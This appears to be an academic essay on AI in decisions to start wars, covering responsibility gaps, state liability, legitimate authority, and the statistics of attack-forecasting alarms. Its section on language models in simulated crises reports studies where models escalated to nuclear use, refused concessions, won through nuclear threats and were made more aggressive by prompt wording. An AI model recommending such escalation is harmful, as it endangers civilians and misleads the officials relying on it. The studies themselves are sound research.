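Oimann (2023) surveys the debate about autonomous weapons and finds disagreement over whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem and whether anyone can solve them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap, and that even if it did, the gap would not necessarily be a problem.

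One way to deny the gap is to say that the problem is too many responsible people. In the cabinet case, they could include the developers, the officials who bought the system, the staff who ran it and the ministers who acted on it. If several of them were a little careless, each is partly responsible. Working out their shares may be very hard, but that is a problem for investigators and courts. This reply is persuasive for most real failures, which tend to involve some carelessness, but it doesn't show that every failure must.

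Peter Königs calls people who worry about responsibility gaps "pessimists" and puts the burden on them to show when gaps arise and why they matter. A neighbouring country that has been wrongly attacked needs the bombing to stop, and it needs compensation and some assurance that it won't be attacked again. The attacking government can provide all of that without finding anyone blameworthy, as it would after an earthquake or an honest mistake.

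Responsibility gaps matter for two reasons, even if true gaps are very rare. First, Sparrow argues that we owe it to the people killed in a war that someone takes responsibility for their deaths. Second, gaps would be easy to fake. If a good enough forecast excuses a war, a government that wants to go to war has a reason to keep asking the AI until it gets that forecast. The government would be guilty of bad faith, so there would be no real gap, but to outsiders it could look exactly like a government that made an honest mistake.

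### Liability without blame

A state can be legally liable without proof that anyone deserves blame. Deeks explored how far such liability extends in an article for Erskine's project, leaving criminal law aside. According to Erskine and Miller, her three scenarios are called the "Flawed System", the "Poisoned System" and the "Competitive AI System".

In the first, a state's armed underwater vehicles mistake two foreign warships sailing lawfully through its waters for attackers and sink them. In the second, a hostile state has corrupted the data, and the vehicles fire missiles at a third country's cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers and at one of that country's naval centres. The third is the submarine encounter, which begins when one side uses sonar and the other jams it, and escalates after a misread warning shot.

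Deeks tentatively suggests that a state meets her standard of good faith and reasonableness only if it trains the system on enough good data and tests it under realistic conditions. She would also have the state try to hack the system and test it against a rival one, either as part of what is reasonable or under a stricter standard of "abundance of caution". In the flawed-system case, a state that had taken reasonable precautions might have broken no law. In the third scenario, she thinks both states probably acted unreasonably, because anyone should now expect such encounters, though they might have counted as unforeseeable in 2015. The vehicles in her scenarios act autonomously, but she presumes that the flawed-system result would be the same if people had used force on the advice of a decision-support system.

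The cabinet's state could be liable even if none of its ministers deserved blame. Deeks would put the burden of proof on the state. If nobody can reconstruct why the system forecast an attack, the state may be unable to show that its mistake was reasonable, even if it was. A state may also have to pay for damage caused by a reasonable mistake, although lawyers dispute this. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, a state has no right of self-defence if no attack was occurring, however careful its government had been. Several states seemed to reject that reading after the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, when the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact.

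Compensation would address one of the neighbour's strongest complaints. But it would come out of public funds, so citizens who opposed the war would help pay for it, and it would not establish whether the ministers should have known better.

### Whether a machine could have the authority

Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, asks whether a war that a machine started could meet the condition of legitimate authority. He imagines a favorable case in which a system already on duty in peacetime detects a real and imminent threat from an armed group abroad. It correctly determines that diplomacy cannot stop the threat, and it acts before any official can respond, with as little killing as possible. Phillips then asks, "Who went to war here?" The state had the right to decide on war, but in this case it never made that decision.

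One could reply that the state authorised the system beforehand, much as it authorises its officers, but Phillips has two answers. The first is that some defenders of these weapons, notably Duncan MacIntosh, want them to enforce the law impartially, and a machine that does so fights for justice rather than to carry out a nation's political will. This is a problem only for people who share MacIntosh's hopes. Phillips's better answer is that nobody can veto a war that a machine has already started. He draws on Yitzhak Benbaji, who argues that the people in whose name a state fights and the people the war is supposed to benefit must both be able to veto it. In the Gulf War of 1991, those were the Americans and the Kuwaitis. An objection from either group is a sign that the war may be unjust.

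This rules out machines that act too fast for anyone to stop them, but not one that has to wait for a vote in parliament. Phillips also considers dropping the condition, on the grounds that a war that meets all the other conditions should not become wrong because of who started it. He finds it hard to imagine a competent system starting the Iraq War, but he leaves open whether the theory should change.

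A machine's lack of authority to start a war would not create a responsibility gap. Someone who gives his car keys to a ten-year-old has not given the child the right to drive, but he is responsible if the child crashes. A state that let a machine start wars would likewise be responsible for a wrongful war, at least if it could have foreseen that the machine might start one.

In the cabinet case the ministers have the authority and use it, so the condition seems to hold. Benbaji's veto could still be weak in practice, because members of parliament have very little to judge if ministers can tell them only that a system forecasts an attack.

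### Schwarz's criticism of the debate

Elke Schwarz thinks most of this discussion has lost sight of what responsibility is. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay published by *Ethics & International Affairs* in September 2026, she complains that a large literature on the responsibility gap has turned into work on "responsible" design and compliance with the laws of war. She points out that something can be lawful and still wrong. The compliance work also deals mainly with how wars are fought, so a system could pass every such test and still help start a war that should never have begun.

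Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and she takes it to mean answering to the people one's actions affect and treating them as human beings, not data points. On this view, whether or not the ministers had an excuse, they would owe an answer to the families of the people killed at the airfields. Filler, following Walzer, similarly holds that leaders who use violence to prevent a greater evil remain responsible for the wrong they do in preventing it.

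Neither of them explains how to tell a reckless cabinet from an unlucky one, which a theory of blame has to do. But Schwarz is right that the families could reasonably want more than a verdict on whether the ministers followed the correct procedure. They might want the ministers to face them and explain why a forecast was enough.

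## Whether better information helps states meet the just war conditions

If the ministers in the cabinet case had known that their neighbour had no plan to attack, they would not have bombed its airfields. Leaders made such factual mistakes long before computers existed. A system that made them rarer would prevent some unjust wars, and the question of who was to blame for one would arise less often.

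### What AI could add to each condition

Much of the favourable case appears in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018). Under a traditional test, which an American secretary of state set out in 1842, a state may strike before an attack only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Deeks and colleagues think machine learning could help a state estimate how likely another state's preparations are to end in an attack, and how bad that attack would be. It might also help a state identify who attacked it. South Korea took several weeks to conclude that North Korea had sunk a South Korean warship, and a government under pressure to retaliate may not wait that long.

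Earlier warning would also help states meet the last resort condition, because a government with three weeks' notice instead of three days has time to try more alternatives, such as sending an envoy or moving its aircraft out of range. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation in a nuclear crisis if it gave leaders more time to decide. Software could also search through many possible responses, as Go programs do with moves, and estimate whether something short of force would stop the attack.

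Generals might need this help as much as ministers do. The US Army's 2023 handbook on military decision-making lets a commander who is extremely short of time have staff develop only one course of action. A cabinet that receives one plan would struggle to judge whether war is the last resort. AI that combined maps, weather and data on both sides' forces could help the staff prepare several plans in the same time. But the staff could also use it to shorten the list, and then it would matter whether any of the remaining options avoided fighting.

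Deeks and colleagues describe three estimates that a state would want when judging whether striking first is proportionate: the damage it would suffer if it waited, the damage it would do if it struck unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would do in reply. Health officials routinely make similar calculations about false positives and false negatives. Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior political and military officials are as thorough before using force.

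The last benefit is a calmer decision. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) mainly criticises the use of AI in these decisions, but he accepts that revenge, fear and frustration have driven states into reckless wars. A system without those passions, and immune to groupthink, might help leaders to reject wars they cannot win. In 2024, Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler made a similar case about nuclear crises. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their view that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help to work out an adversary's motives, but should complement human judgement rather than replace it because it cannot feel fear or trust. According to Renic, they hope that the combination will give leaders more empathy for the other side, and so prevent the spirals in which each state mistakes the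 other's precautions for aggression. A president could, for instance, ask the system whether fear alone might explain an adversary's missile movements.

### Two forecasting systems

The best-known trial was of Raven Sentry, a model that contractors and US special forces intelligence officers used in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021. It looked for correlations between past violence and open sources such as weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. It reportedly predicted the time, place and death toll of insurgent attacks with 70 per cent accuracy.

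The 70 per cent figure is impressive, but attacks in Afghanistan were frequent, so the model had many examples to learn from. It is also unclear whether attacks followed 70 per cent of the warnings or the model predicted 70 per cent of the attacks, and these rates can be very different when attacks are rare.

A claim by Rhombus Power bears much more directly on the decision to start a war. The company says its models anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and, about four weeks ahead, estimated the starting date "almost to the day". The models were trained on roughly ten years of data, beginning just before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Even if this is true, it is one success, and how much it shows about the models' reliability depends on how often they warned of invasions that never came. American officials also warned publicly of the invasion for weeks beforehand.

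Deeks and colleagues are cautious about forecasting conventional attacks. They think machine learning is well suited to detecting cyberattacks, which leave measurable patterns in network traffic. But armed attacks are rare, and so varied that comparing them may be pointless. Governments also bluff, as Iraq did in the 1990s when it moved troops towards the Kuwaiti border. Deeks and colleagues suggest that states may need to put off building such systems until they have enough data.

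### What an alarm would mean

Suppose that 1 per cent of international crises lead to an attack. A government has a system that raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks, but also raises one in 5 per cent of the crises that end peacefully. In 10,000 crises, the results would look like this:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
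| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system raises 585 alarms and an attack follows 90 of them, so an alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. But a minister who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of attacks" could easily think that an attack is 90 per cent likely after an alarm.

This mistake could make an unjust war look permissible. Suppose that a first strike would kill 1,000 people and would certainly prevent an attack that would kill 5,000. If the attack is 90 per cent likely, the strike prevents 4,500 deaths on average, and ministers might well call it proportionate. If the attack is 15 per cent likely, the strike prevents only about 770 deaths on average, fewer than it causes. (Proportionality isn't just a matter of counting deaths, and many philosophers think a state needs a stronger reason to kill people than to save them, which makes the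 strike harder still to defend.)

Erskine's term "predicted permissibility" covers this danger of false certainty. She also worries that forecasts will change what leaders count as meeting the conditions. For example, a government might at first treat a risk score above 80 as one reason among several to think an attack is imminent, and later treat it as the definition of "imminent". This differs from automation bias because ministers could question every score and still have lowered the standard.

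A starting estimate of 1 per cent may be too low. If a neighbour has massed 100,000 soldiers on the border, ministers might reasonably start from 10 per cent, and the same alarm would then mean a 67 per cent chance of attack, provided the alarm is new evidence. If the system raised it because it had detected the same soldiers, the ministers would be counting them twice. Deeks and colleagues warn against a machine that reports a 90 per cent chance of attack and nothing else. They want it to show the evidence behind that figure, such as satellite images of troops or the state's past behaviour in similar circumstances. Ministers could then see what they had already taken into account and what the machine had missed.

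A better system would help, but for an alarm to mean a 90 per cent chance of attack in the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, testers would have to run the system on about 3,000 peaceful crises without a false alarm. The International Crisis Behavior project, a standard academic dataset, lists only about 500 crises since 1918.

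Of the 9,415 crises in which the system raises no alarm, only 10, or about one in a thousand, end in an attack. Even ministers who had put the chance of attack at 50 per cent should lower it to about 10 per cent if there is no alarm. A system whose alarms are too unreliable to justify a strike might therefore still give a nervous cabinet a good reason to wait.

### Language models in simulated crises

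A cabinet might also ask a language model what to do. Researchers have tested such models in simulated crises, and most of the results are worrying.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Claude reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

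GPT-5.2 reached that level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Still, the result is troubling for the cabinet case. If the ministers had then asked a model for advice, they would have done so under a 72-hour deadline that came from another machine's forecast.

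The models' predictions of each other were often good, but they failed at some of the worst moments. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A leader deciding whether a neighbour is bluffing needs a system that is reliable at such moments.

Payne's models were playing to win, which is different from advising a government on whether a war would be just. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that task by asking eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in 151 scenarios. Half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, but in the escalation scenarios they recommended threatening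 or using them in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A minister who asked once would see one confident answer, with no sign that the next might be different. Officials could partly address this by asking many times and reporting the spread, but that would not reveal errors a model makes every time.

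Even the language a model reasons in can change what it recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which a nuclear-armed state could destroy a defenceless rival without risk. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. The instructions didn't mention civilians or morality and told the models that their leaders expected to win, which partly explains the high launch rates. But an official in a hurry might also fail to mention civilians. Claude launched in one of the 13 English runs where it raised moral considerations itself, and in 11 of the other 17.

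Elbaum and Panter (2025) are more optimistic, because they found in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can easily change this behaviour. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

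Their result shows that a bad prompt can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. However, the score did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a state that gave in to an invader could have scored well. Just war theory sometimes permits fighting, and a good adviser would have to recognise those cases too. If one instruction can make a model more peaceful, a government that wants a war can write another that makes it more aggressive. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models recommended nuclear options significantly more often.

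None of these experiments compared the models with human leaders. According to Payne, an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Companies have since released more capable models, which may behave differently, so a government would need to test the system it planned to use with the instructions its staff would give it.

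### Whether leaders could have a duty to ask

If a forecasting system were reliable, a government that ignored it would look negligent. Ministers already have a duty to look for evidence against the case for war, and the system would be another source of such evidence.

Deeks and colleagues ask whether a system has to predict as well as people do, or better, before a state uses it. Perhaps a state could have a duty to consult a system that does neither, because a second opinion can be valuable even if it is less accurate than the first, as long as it tends to be wrong in different cases. But ministers would need some evidence that the system was better than guesswork. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, point out that realistic tests may be impossible until leaders have made real decisions and seen the consequences. Striking first can also make it impossible to tell whether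 a prediction was right, since if the cabinet bombs the airfields and no attack comes, its supporters will say that the strike prevented one.

The duty to use AI is much clearer for narrower tasks. Analysts can check every week whether software counts tanks correctly in satellite images, so a cabinet that went to war without using a well-tested version would have to explain why. They can check forecasts of a foreign leader's intentions far less often.

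A government with a duty to consult a warning system would not have to follow its output, and an alarm alone would not permit a strike. A government that wanted to strike first without an alarm should have to explain what information it had that the system lacked. It might have good evidence, such as a source inside the other government, and in the example above the system gives no warning of one attack in ten.

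### Renic's objection

Renic thinks the hope for better forecasts is largely misplaced, even for judging whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, the condition that seems to suit forecasts best. He has three main reasons.

Success in war has no common scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. The meaning varies between wars and can change during one, so a system that learns from past "victories" may be comparing outcomes that have little in common.

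Renic also argues that some of the factors that decide wars are hard to quantify. AI could improve on comparisons like the Global Firepower ranking, which compares 145 militaries by size, equipment, money, geography and resources. But wars also depend on morale, will and luck. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, but the war was still going on three years later.

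He worries most about the people who use the forecasts. He wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", by which he means accepting that foresight has limits, that uncertainty will never go away and that ambition in war is dangerous. A machine that produces an optimal plan encourages them instead to see war as an engineering problem. He fears that leaders will stop asking what a just peace would be and what should be sacrificed for it, because no system can calculate the answer.

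One of Renic's two examples is Vietnam, where American leaders relied on statistics that were often irrelevant or wrong, measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and underestimated the will of the North Vietnamese and Vietcong. The other is the 2011 intervention in Libya. NATO was always going to defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and Renic thinks a good enough AI system would have confirmed this. But Libya collapsed politically after the war, and slave markets later appeared there. A correct forecast of military victory would have made the intervention look better than it was.

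Both cases support his point about asking the wrong question, but they are weaker evidence against AI, since people made both mistakes without the systems he criticises. In Libya, a government could have asked a system what had happened to other countries within five years of a foreign-backed overthrow. The answer would have been uncertain, but it might have made ministers think about the peace before they started bombing. Similarly, ministers are responsible for deciding what success in Ukraine would mean, and once they have done so, they can ask for a forecast of that outcome. As Renic says, the forecast would still be unreliable for lack of comparable cases.

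Renic concedes that human leaders have a "dismal historical record". He writes that for as long as there have been wars, the people fighting them have overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses, even when their cause was just. This makes it hard to reject forecasting systems only because they are fallible. If unaided leaders are wrong most of the time about how a war will go, a system that was wrong somewhat less often could save many lives. To reject such a system, Renic would have to show that it would damage leaders' judgement more than it improved their information.

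He can reply that tools change the questions people ask. An office that gets a precise figure for military victory every morning, and nothing comparable about the peace, will probably spend more time on the figure. He also warns of "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be wiser. Football goalkeepers, for example, dive at penalties when they might do better to stay still. A system that keeps presenting new options could make that tendency worse. This is plausible, but his evidence from AI itself is a report in which staff using Lavender, a system Israel has used to generate targets in Gaza, described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Those staff were working through a long list during a war. Ministers deciding whether to start a war may be more careful, and no experiment has tested whether forecasts make them less careful.

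So Renic's argument is mostly an objection to one way of using the systems, although he may be right that governments will drift into it. His recommendations fit this reading. He wants states to leave enough slack in the process for people to weigh the political, legal and moral questions, and he wants them to identify the points at which users are no longer able or inclined to overrule the machine. A government could do both and keep its forecasting system, but it would have to give up some of the speed that made the system attractive.
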